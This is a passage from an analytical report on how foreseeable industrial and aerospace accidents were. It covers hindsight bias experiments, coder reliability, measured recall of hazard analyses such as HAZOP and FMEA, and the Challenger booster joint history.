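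To test whether people could set the outcome aside, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as if they hadn't known it, and the average gap was still 9.2 points. Another 94 students had to guess other students' answers, and those who knew an outcome gave it 8.7 points more than those who didn't. This task is the closest of the three to accident coding, because a coder also has to work out what other people could see beforehand. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the USSR, and later tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. An engineer who says after an accident that the team had always worried about a particular valve may be making the same mistake in good faith.

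Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias in an engineering decision. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. Ice or debris could lodge under the bridge in winter and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. One group heard a recording set at a planning meeting before the first winter. The others heard almost the same evidence in a recording set at a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery.

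At the planning meeting, 6 of 25 participants (24%) would have hired the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57%) thought the city should have done so and held it liable. The judge warned roughly half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone, but this made almost no difference (56% held the city liable, against 58% without the warning). The 33-point gap between the meeting and the trial is uncertain because the groups were small, with a rough 95% interval of 11 to 54 points. Part of the gap may also arise because people are readier to assign blame at a trial than at a planning meeting.

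The evidence gave the city a reasonable case. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years. Even if debris had caused a flood in each of those years, the rate would be about 8%, below the threshold, although five years are too few to estimate it precisely. Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledge that the planning group might have been the biased one, since people may underestimate the risk of things that have not happened yet.

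In both versions, a city memorandum had listed flooding as a hazard and recommended considering a winter operator. The failure mode was in the analysis, and the participants disagreed only about whether the city had been wrong to dismiss it. Hindsight bias can therefore distort the three shares in different directions. It lowers the standard share if coders read a failure mode into an analysis that didn't list it, but it can raise the broad share if coders too readily decide that analysts underrated a listed hazard.

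Some of this updating is legitimate, because an accident is evidence about how likely it was. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have failed to consider outcomes systematically as evidence of this kind. Suppose an analyst thinks a plant's explosion rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 a year, and the plant explodes in its first year. The higher rate now has a probability of 99%. But coders usually study a plant because it exploded, and among 10,000 plants that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding in a year, one explosion a year is expected. An explosion alone therefore doesn't justify the code "underrated". The coder needs other evidence, such as test results that the analysts misread.

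Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. Each case had a second version, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or the reverse. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the proportion of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect appeared in 15 of the 21 pairs.

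These anaesthetists resemble accident investigators more closely than Fischhoff's students do, since they were experts judging case files from their own field. But every patient had been harmed, so the experiment tested the effect of the harm's severity, and the anaesthetists were judging the quality of care, not whether anyone had foreseen the injury. Psychologists use the term outcome bias when the result of a decision affects how people rate its quality. Baron and Hershey (1988) found it in judgements of medical decisions and gambles, even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, and Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reported a preregistered replication in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Outcome bias is a particular worry for collections of famous disasters, because all of them had severe outcomes.

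### How large and how reliable the effect is

Two meta-analyses found a smaller effect than these examples might suggest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely. It estimated that the bias might change nobody's decisions, and would change those of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task and the kind of outcome information. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.42. The two results agree fairly well, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are equal in size. A difference of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome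 give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, so hindsight bias in accident coding may be smaller than average. They also found that the effects were no smaller in studies that tried to reduce the bias, which is consistent with the failure of the judge's warning in the drawbridge experiment.

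Recent replications disagree. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025), a preprint, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference, although a looser analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures, but the two failures are worded so similarly that they may come from a single sample. Given the number of earlier studies, the bias is probably real, but its size in a new setting such as accident coding is much less certain.

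A coder who has the hazard analysis is less exposed to hindsight bias than all these participants, because whether a document contains an entry is largely a question of fact. The bias can still affect how the coder interprets an entry. In the example of the pressurised tank, suppose the HAZOP record says "check condition of rupture disk". A coder who knows about the pinhole may count this as an entry for pinholes, whereas one who doesn't may read it as routine maintenance. The risk of bias is greater when deciding whether a failure mode was unknown or only unlisted, because a coder who knows exactly what to search for can keep looking through old journals until they find a mention of it.

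### Whether independent coders agree

The coding scheme with the most evidence on agreement is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts the human causes of accidents into 19 categories covering individual errors and the conditions behind them. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement, and that agreement was higher where coders had more training and kept to the original scheme. Wiegmann and Shappell created HFACS, so they are not neutral reviewers. In the largest test described here, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, had 125 safety professionals classify 95 causes from real accidents and judged the scheme reliable.

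Results from working organisations are less encouraging. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, Olsen (2011) tested air traffic controllers and human factors specialists in a small military organisation and found low consensus. Burnham, of the US Air Force Safety Center, argued in a letter responding to the 2015 review that the data were insufficient to show that the scheme was reliable. He noted that the Air Force had stopped coding two classes of ground mishap in October 2015 because the US military's version was unreliable. Even the favourable results may be weak evidence that people can code foresight reliably. The professionals in the study by Ergai and colleagues sorted a list of causes taken from accident reports, which is probably easier than deciding whether somebody had foreseen a cause.

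None of these studies tests whether coders agree on which accidents were foreseen. If they agreed about as well as coders using HFACS do under good conditions, they would still disagree fairly often. *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, by Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues, reports a kappa of about 0.64 among three trained analysts who coded events in operating theatres. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose two coders reach 0.64 and each calls 30% of accidents unforeseen. They would agree on 58% of cases by chance alone (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) and on about 85% overall, so in a set of 40 accidents they would disagree on about six.

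Even perfect agreement between coders would not show that their codes are correct. Two coders who know the outcome may both mistake "check condition of rupture disk" for a warning about pinholes, and this shared error would not lower kappa.

### Who gains from each answer

People with a stake in whether a failure was foreseeable also put pressure on how it is classified. In American negligence law, Kamin and Rachlinski explain, courts should judge defendants on what they should have known before the accident, and they often ask whether the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm. An operator may owe nothing if it persuades the court that nobody could have foreseen the failure, which also saves its liability insurer money. Injured people gain by persuading the court that the danger was obvious. Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, an article about trial advocacy,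 uses the drawbridge experiment to show what is at stake for lawyers on both sides. Reformers also gain if a disaster is judged foreseeable, because that strengthens the case for new rules or new managers. But an insurer whose policy excludes known defects might prefer evidence that the operator knew.

Each side can describe the accident truthfully at the level of detail that suits it. The tank owner's lawyer will describe a pinhole that held the disk shut while a closed line gave the controller a false reading, a sequence that no analysis contained. The injured worker's lawyer will describe a tank that burst from overpressure, which is on the first page of the HAZOP record. A researcher who takes the description from a court judgment or a company statement may also adopt that side's answer about whether the failure was foreseen.

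The incentives can also affect the hazard analysis before any accident happens. In the drawbridge trial, the city's memorandum was evidence for the plaintiff. Kamin and Rachlinski expect biased courts to make companies spend more on precautions than the risk justifies, but a company might instead write down fewer hazards. Accidents from the omitted hazards would then count as unlisted, although the company's engineers had known about the danger. None of the studies above measured how strong these pressures are, so there is no reason to assume that the opposing ones cancel out.

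### Correcting a count for miscoding

If researchers knew how often coders made each kind of mistake, they could correct the final share. Call an accident unforeseen if its true code is unknown or unlisted, so that the quantity to recover is the standard share. Let $p$ be the true share, $s$ the fraction of unforeseen accidents that coders recognise as such, and $f$ the fraction of foreseen accidents that they wrongly label unforeseen. The share they report is

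$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 accidents were unforeseen. Coders who recognise 60% of these label 180 correctly and code the other 120 as foreseen, perhaps because of hindsight bias. If they also code 5% of the 700 foreseen accidents, or 35, as unforeseen, they report a total of 215 unforeseen accidents. That is 21.5% of all accidents, when the true figure is 30%.

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

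$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.215-0.05}{0.60-0.05} = 0.30$$

The formula recovers the right answer because the example assumes the error rates are known exactly. The 60% and 5% are invented, and nobody can derive real values from the psychology experiments, because a shift of 10.8 points in judged probability cannot be converted into a rate of wrong codes. The next table shows the true share that a reported 21.5% would imply under other error rates.

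| Unforeseen accidents recognised | No foreseen accidents mislabelled | 5% mislabelled | 10% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54% | 47% | 38% |
| 60% | 36% | 30% | 23% |
| 80% | 27% | 22% | 16% |

The same reported figure is therefore compatible with a true share from 16% to 54%. This range doesn't include sampling error, which the correction magnifies. If coders label 43 of 200 accidents unforeseen, the 95% interval for the reported share is about 16% to 27%. Correcting for mislabelling, with $s$ known to be 60% and $f$ known to be 5%, widens it to 20% to 40%. The interval widens further as $s$ gets closer to $f$. If they are equal, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. A reported share below $f$ gives a negative answer, which usually means that the assumed value of $f$ is too high.

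Researchers could estimate the error rates by testing coders on constructed cases, for which the researchers know whether the hazard analysis contains the failure mode. If coders correctly classified 30 of 50 unforeseen cases, the estimate of $s$ would be 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. With $f$ fixed at 5%, a reported share of 21.5% would imply a true share between 24% and 40%. This is a clear improvement on the table, but it assumes that coders make mistakes at the same rate on real disasters as on constructed cases. They may well do worse on real disasters, since Fischhoff found the largest effects for the least expected outcomes.

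### A procedure for coding

Coders should use only documents dated before the accident to judge whether a cause was foreseen. Interviews and memoirs can help them find those documents, but the Nixon study suggests that people's memories of what they expected are unreliable. Someone should also write down the failure mode, at a fixed level of detail, before reading the hazard analysis, so that the analysis's wording can't influence the description.

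The coder then quotes the entry that supports the code, with its date, and names the control that entry points to. Another reader can then check whether "check condition of rupture disk" would really have led anyone to fit a gauge behind the disk, as the control-based rule requires. If there is no entry to quote, the coder records the failure mode as not listed.

Two people should code each accident independently, and one of them should not know the outcome. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, similarly recommends that reviewers of medical errors not learn the outcome and that an independent panel follow a structured assessment. Telling a coder to ignore the outcome is a poor substitute, judging by Fischhoff's experiment, in which the outcome still influenced students who were told to ignore it.

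A coder who doesn't know the outcome can be given ten failure modes to look for, of which one caused the accident and nine are plausible alternatives described in the same detail. The coder looks for all ten in the hazard analysis, then spends equal time on each in the outside literature, so that the search for the actual cause doesn't go on indefinitely. If a coder who knows the outcome finds an entry for the actual cause and the uninformed coder doesn't, hindsight is a likely explanation. This method will not work well for Challenger or Chernobyl, which most engineers would recognise at once, so it is better suited to lesser-known accidents.

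Researchers should publish coders' disagreements along with each coder's quotations. If two coders agree that 5 of 20 accidents were unforeseen and disagree about 3 more, reporting a range of 25% to 40% is more informative than settling the three cases privately and reporting a single figure.

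## Tests of how many hazards an analysis finds

Researchers measure how complete a hazard analysis is by comparing it with an independent source, usually a set of incident reports. They calculate its recall, which is the fraction of events, or of faults planted by an experimenter, that the analysis contained. If 20 things went wrong in a plant and the analysis contained 12 of them, its recall was 60%.

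Jouko Suokas, a Finnish safety researcher, was one of the first to test hazard analysis this way. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), he separated three questions: whether independent analysts reach the same results, whether a method finds what other methods find, and, as the only test of recall, whether it finds the causes of actual accidents.

### Hazard lists compared with real events

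Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of incidents at seven Finnish process plants and took another 18 from a databank. They judged which contributing causes four methods would have found in a plant-wide analysis. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which looks at what operators might do wrong) and the management oversight and risk tree (a standard tree of management failings). Overall, they judged that the methods would have found 55% of the causes, including 66% of physical causes, 49% of human ones and 33% of those in management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest to find.

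Nobody ran these analyses on the plants before the incidents. The evaluators already knew what had gone wrong when they judged what each method would have found, so hindsight bias may have raised the figure. They also expected the methods to cover management causes mainly in general terms, and a general entry often doesn't identify a specific control.

The 55% is recall for causes. Recall for accidents could be well above that, because most accidents have several causes and, under the control-based rule, one specific entry is enough to count an accident as listed. Suppose an accident has three causes, that removing any one of them would have prevented it, and that analysts have an independent 55% chance of finding each. They would find all three 17% of the time (0.55³) and at least one 91% of the time (1 − 0.45³). Real causes are not independent, since a team that overlooks one maintenance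 error will probably overlook the next, so 91% is too high.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams at an English hospital trust that each did an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 (59%) of the 22 relevant incidents in the trust's database from the previous three years. The nine they missed were seven omitted doses and two prescriptions for the wrong route of administration.

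Omitted doses were the most commonly reported failure, and neither team had listed them. Adding one row, "dose not given", would have raised recall from 59% to 91% (20 of 22). Recall measured on events can therefore depend heavily on a few common failures, and a team with a nearly complete list can score badly. The incidents had also happened before the teams met, so this was an easier test than predicting future incidents.

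Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, ran a similar test on lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. A team of seven spent a total of about 30 staff hours listing 36 failure modes. The list did not cover 13 of 38 reported incidents. Six of these were delays and three were problems with appointment times. In the other four, staff twice failed to take a scheduled image, nobody told a patient that the aim of treatment had changed, and a software fault produced a plan that the machine could not deliver. Gilmore and Rowbottom say that the team talked mostly about people doing the wrong thing, and much less about people acting late or not at all. The omitted antibiotic doses fit the same pattern.

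The software fault is hard to classify. The manufacturer called it rare and unpredictable, and Gilmore and Rowbottom counted it as missed. But the list already had an entry for a planner producing an undeliverable plan, and one of the controls was to check that the plan could be delivered. If that check would also have caught the faulty plan, the control-based rule would count the incident as listed.

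Gilmore and Rowbottom also cite an earlier test by Yang and colleagues on stereotactic body radiotherapy, which delivers a few high, precisely aimed doses. The analysts in that test had missed 13 of 33 incidents.

| Test | Incidents | Covered by the FMEA | Recall | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues, antibiotics | 22 | 13 | 59% | 39% to 77% |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom, lung radiotherapy | 38 | 25 | 66% | 50% to 79% |
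| Yang and colleagues, stereotactic radiotherapy | 33 | 20 | 61% | 44% to 75% |

The three results are close, but their intervals are wide and should probably be wider, because they treat repeated incidents of one type as independent. All three tests also used the same method in the same field. In the lung radiotherapy test, Gilmore led the FMEA, drafted the first list of failure modes and later compared the analysis with incidents himself. Staff reported incidents voluntarily, and doctors reported none of the 38, so errors that only a doctor would notice may be missing from the count. Staff may also not notice errors that nobody thought of in advance, in which case the true recall is lower than the table suggests.

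None of the 38 lung radiotherapy incidents harmed anyone. The incidents that the FMEA missed had low severity scores, as did those missed in the test by Yang and colleagues. Perhaps analysts find a larger share of the hazards that could kill someone, because those are what they look for. These tests can't confirm that, since they included no disasters.

### How far two teams agree

The two antibiotic teams worked on the same process in the same trust, and each listed 50 failures. Only 17 were on both lists.

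That overlap provides a second way to estimate recall, without data on incidents. Suppose the teams searched independently and every failure was equally easy to find. Team B's list would then be a random sample of all the failures, and the fraction of it that team A also found would estimate team A's recall. That fraction is 17 out of 50, or 34%. If team A's 50 failures are 34% of the total, the total is about 147. Together the teams listed 83 different failures (50 + 50 − 17), or about 56% of the estimated total.

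This is close to the 59% from the incident reports, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Both teams will tend to list the failures that are easiest to think of, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the true recall is probably lower than 34%. But if the teams described the same failure at different levels of detail, a strict comparison may have missed some matches and made the overlap look too small. The 59% is based on both teams' combined work, and one team alone would probably have covered fewer incidents.

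Analysts also disagree about how much a listed failure matters. In the lung radiotherapy study, team members separately scored 34 failure modes from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. For half of the modes, at least one score differed by more than 5 points between members. The usual practice is to multiply the three scores and deal with the highest products first. Treating the wrong patient scored 10 for severity and 2 for each of the others, giving a product of 40 and a rank of 31st out of 36. A positioning error of less than 5 millimetres ranked fourth. Both count as found when recall is measured, but a hospital that followed the ranking might do little to prevent treatment of the wrong patient.

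### Comparisons between methods

In *Results Matter*, MacGregor compared HAZOP with process flow failure modes (PFFM), a method in which the facilitator follows the process through the plant and writes down possible causes of trouble before the meeting. He took three completed HAZOPs of oil and gas facilities and applied PFFM to the same drawings without looking at the HAZOP worksheets. The HAZOP teams had listed 822 causes, 49% as many as the 1,682 he found with PFFM.

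MacGregor promotes PFFM, and the 49% is measured against the length of his own list, which has not been independently checked against events, so it is not a reliable measure of HAZOP's recall. For the largest facility, an oil refinery unit called a delayed coker, 95 causes appeared only in the HAZOP and 1,024 only in PFFM. The 1,024 led to 111 recommendations, so many of these causes probably needed no new control, although one recommendation can cover several causes. MacGregor also estimates that one facilitator's HAZOPs leave about 32 potentially serious gaps a year. This assumes that a tenth of the missed causes could release hazardous material and that a tenth of those lack adequate safeguards, but he gives no data for either assumption.

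A comparison of HAZOP with STPA comes closer to a test of recall because it uses a real incident. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of the carbon dioxide removal system in a fertilizer plant. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed the system before it started running and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the system lacked a function to shut off a seal gas supply valve when the methanator, a reactor that removes leftover carbon oxides, tripped. The HAZOP had not identified the need for this function. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire then analysed the system using information available before the plant started, and found the causes. It had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and took less than half the time.

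The test's strengths are its blinding and its use of experts on both sides. But it covers only one event, at a plant where HAZOP was already known to have missed something, so HAZOP could not have come out ahead. A fair comparison would also include incidents that HAZOP had predicted, to see whether STPA would have missed any. Leveson, who developed STPA, writes that there have been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP and that more are needed. She also notes that many published comparisons are biased the other way, because they set experienced HAZOP teams against STPA beginners.

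### Why teams miss hazards

A HAZOP team works through the plant one section, or node, at a time. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, points out that this makes it harder to see an accident whose causes lie in different sections. Teams can add a node that covers the whole plant, but he doubts that this reliably solves the problem. Like Miller and Lakhani, he says that teams tend to dismiss sequences of several failures, and he adds that such sequences are also harder to imagine. He gives arguments but no data, and he wrote the paper partly to defend teams against lawyers who blame them after an accident. Even so, his arguments fit much of what MacGregor found.

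MacGregor's clearest example is a power cut. The HAZOP teams had considered the failure of each pump and valve separately and assumed that this covered a loss of power. But a power cut can stop several pumps, some of the valves and the electric heating on the pipes at the same time, and considering each failure separately does not cover that. Two of the three HAZOPs also left out fire around the equipment.

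Drawings cause other omissions. According to MacGregor, HAZOP teams assume that hand-operated valves are in the positions shown on the plant's drawings. An operator who suspects otherwise may say nothing, perhaps because he isn't sure or has lost track of which valve the team is discussing. Teams can also miss equipment when drawings are crowded. At the coker, PFFM covered several systems that the HAZOP had left out, including steam turbines and chemical injection units, and produced 29 recommendations for them.

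At one of the smaller facilities, the HAZOP listed 96% as many causes as PFFM in the first section of the plant and 20% as many in the last. MacGregor suggests that the team was tired or short of time. Tiredness would fit with Pasman and Rogers's advice to stop after half a day. But the second facility showed no such decline.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows how a hazard analysis can be wrong about chemistry and start-up. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after replacing its catalyst. Leveson explains that everyone believed ethylbenzene and the catalyst could not react. Tests had originally supported that belief, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. They did react, pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The automatic control system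 gave operators little help because engineers had set it up for normal running. The failure mode was already known, since other Shell installations had had similar incidents without an explosion. It counts as underrated rather than unlisted if the plant's own analysis had considered the reaction and ruled it out.

A better procedure would help with the power cut, and a walk around the plant would help with the valves. Neither would have revealed the reaction at Moerdijk. Finding it required somebody to test the new catalyst or hear about the earlier incidents. Wu and Lind (2017), in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, make the related criticism that when methods depend on expert judgement, experts may struggle to identify hazards they have not met before.

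### What repeated studies find

Companies repeat HAZOPs on the same unit every few years, so a later team may find a hazard that an earlier one missed. Kenny (2019), in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, reports that at ExxonMobil each repeat HAZOP of a unit found substantially fewer medium and higher risks. He attributes the decline to the earlier studies, which found the larger risks and led the company to reduce them.

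The decline could also mean that successive teams miss the same hazards. Suppose a unit has 100 hazards. Any HAZOP team has an 80% chance of spotting each of 70 of them, and no HAZOP team ever spots the other 30. On average, the first study finds 56 hazards, the second about 11 more and the third about 2. The figures would be the same if the unit had only those 70 hazards. Falling returns show that a method has found most of the hazards it can find, but a different method or an accident might still reveal the other 30.

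ExxonMobil responded by replacing some of the repeats with a shorter study, the Delta HAZOP, which looks at what has changed since the previous study. Kenny acknowledges that it misses anything the previous team missed. In his main example, the company had rated the risk of overfilling a tower at a petrochemical unit as low. The new team found that a critical high-level alarm had gone off 14 times since that assessment. Steam shortages kept shutting down the unit, so operators had to restart it far more often than the old assessment assumed. They might also have grown used to the alarm, which was so low on the tower that it sounded at ordinary levels. The team raised the risk to medium for this tower and seven similar ones.

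The earlier HAZOP had listed overfilling the tower as a hazard, so a disaster caused by it would have counted as underrated. That would have raised the broad share but not the standard share. If this example is typical, repeated studies of an old plant may do more to correct ratings than to add failure modes.

### From recall to the share of disasters

The hospital tests suggest a recall of about 60%, but unlisted hazards may cause more than 40% of disasters, because good controls mainly prevent those from listed hazards, as in the earlier example of 100 failure modes. In the antibiotic test, the incidents happened before the FMEA, so the hospital had not yet acted on its list. If it then cut incidents of the listed types by 95%, they would fall from 13 to 0.65 over the next three years, and the nine others would make up 93% of the total.

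Analysts may find a larger proportion of the hazards that could destroy a plant than of those that cause minor incidents, which would lower the share of disasters from unlisted modes. But Baybutt's point about sequences of several failures suggests that they find a smaller proportion. The table applies the earlier formula for the share of accidents from unlisted modes, assuming that listed modes would cause 60%, 80% or 95% of disasters if there were no controls.

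| Recall for disasters | No effective controls | Controls cut listed disasters by 50% | By 80% | By 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| 80% | 20% | 33% | 56% | 83% |
| 95% | 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% |

Only the top left cell gives the 40% obtained by simple subtraction, and it describes a plant where people listed the hazards but did nothing effective about them. General defences such as blast walls would again lower the unlisted share. To choose a cell, a researcher would need to know the recall for disasters and how well the controls work. The tests so far have measured recall only for minor incidents, and none measured the effect of the controls.

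## Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttles Challenger and Columbia broke up in 1986 and 2003, each with a crew of seven. The inquiries published many dated engineering documents, which show what NASA and its contractors had written about each failure mode before the accidents.

At launch, a shuttle consisted of the orbiter (the winged craft that carried the crew), an External Tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and two solid-fuel boosters. Challenger's accident started in a booster and Columbia's started on the tank, and in both the damage spread to another part of the vehicle. The two accidents are therefore useful for checking whether the code depends on how much of that path a hazard analysis must include.

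### The booster joint on the Critical Items List

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. A tongue on one segment fitted into a slot on the next, two rubber O-rings sealed the gap, and putty was meant to keep hot gas away from the rings. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, had adapted the design from the Air Force's reliable Titan III rocket, which used one O-ring per joint. The second ring was a backup in case the first failed.

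Thiokol had calculated that the pressure at ignition would squeeze the joint closed. In a 1977 test, engineers pressurized a case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor, and the joint opened instead, by up to 0.052 inches. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes the dispute that followed. Thiokol's engineers did not expect serious trouble, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable" and recommended changing the joint. In January 1978 he drafted a memo, which his branch chief signed, calling a proper seal "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure." A second memo a year later warned that the backup ring could lose contact with the metal, and the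 Commission found no reply to either memo.

These memos were written eight years before the accident, so the failure mode cannot be coded "unknown." The Critical Items List shows whether the system's own hazard analysis included it. The list covered parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and each entry gave a failure mode, its causes and its effects, much like a row of an FMEA.

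NASA put the joint on the list in November 1980 as Criticality 1R, where the R meant that a backup existed. But according to the same entry, nobody knew whether the backup ring would seal once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme in 1986, told the Commission that he would have rated an entry with that wording as plain Criticality 1. Marshall's managers had reached the same conclusion after further tests, and removed the R on 17 December 1982. The new entry listed the effect of a leak as loss of mission, vehicle and crew, through burning of the metal and "probable case burst resulting in fire and deflagration." Its "rationale for retention" was that the first ring would seal safely on its own, as the single ring on the Titan had.

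The programme's rules required a system like this to survive one failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. NASA headquarters approved one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Michael Weeks, who signed it, later said that people thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program." Several managers still believed that the second ring would work unless the parts were at the unfavourable end of their size tolerances. The Commission could not find that qualification in the list or the waiver.

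### Damage on earlier flights

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them by 0.053 inches, but this was not reported at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. After two rings were damaged on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could never exceed 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut out of it had still sealed. Based on that 5% margin, NASA accepted that some erosion would occur and kept flying.

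A safety check was making the damage more frequent. Technicians tested each joint by pumping air between the two rings, and from 1984 they used a higher pressure in the joints between segments to make sure the putty was not hiding a bad seal. The air blew holes in the putty, and during launch those holes focused jets of hot gas on the first ring. The booster's nozzle joint had the same problem. As NASA raised the test pressure there in two steps, the proportion of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the Commission they had known about this effect.

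In April 1985, the first O-ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. It lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The second O-ring also eroded, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold on flying until somebody resolved the problem or justified continuing. He waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last. The Rogers Commission found that the top two levels of shuttle management did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

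Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his vice president in July 1985 that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it was "a jump ball" whether the joint would hold, and that a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good second seal in those joints was "most critical", but that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks.

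### The argument about cold

The coldest launch before Challenger's was in January 1985, with the joints at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas got past the first O-ring in two of the joints between segments, and for the first time heat reached a second O-ring. Thiokol reported that low temperature had made this more likely. Its analysis went to the next level of review as an 18-page briefing but reached the top level as a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. The chart described the risk as acceptable partly because of "redundancy", more than two years after NASA had stopped listing the joint as redundant.

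Later that year Thiokol tested how well an O-ring followed a metal surface moving away from it. The joint needed to seal in a fraction of a second. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a teleconference that they recommended not launching below 53°F. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials explained that they had rejected the advice because the data "didn't hold together." Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified to the Rogers Commission that the data were not totally conclusive but did show things "going in the wrong direction". After NASA rejected the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their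 engineers and supported the launch. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection, and the Rogers Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the call. The air temperature was 36°F when Challenger took off, and Mulloy testified to the Rogers Commission that the written launch criteria allowed launches at temperatures as low as 31°F.

The managers on the call had compared only the flights with damaged rings, which took place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. The joints between segments were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones.

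The higher test pressure could also explain the damage, because all four cold flights took place after NASA introduced it. But among the 15 flights launched after that change, damage still occurred on all four cold flights and only two of the eleven warm ones, a split that would happen by chance about once in 90 times. Both sets of odds make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because anyone who divides the flights into cold and warm at 65°F has already seen which ones were damaged. Still, the flight data were available before the launch, and the Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done the analysis.

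### From the leak to the breakup

Smoke came out of a joint in Challenger's right booster less than a second after ignition. It stopped within three seconds, but a flame appeared near the same place at 58.8 seconds. According to the Rogers Commission, the airflow and a ring on the booster bent the flame towards the External Tank, which it reached at about 60 seconds. Hydrogen began to leak from the tank about five seconds later. At 72 seconds the strut holding the lower end of the booster came loose, and the booster swung round and hit the tank. The tank broke up in a burst of burning propellant, and aerodynamic forces tore the orbiter apart.

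NASA had correctly predicted in its Critical Items List that a leaking booster joint would kill the crew, but it had described the mechanism as a "probable case burst." Neither of Challenger's booster cases burst, and both boosters flew out of the fireball and kept flying until an Air Force officer destroyed them by remote command.

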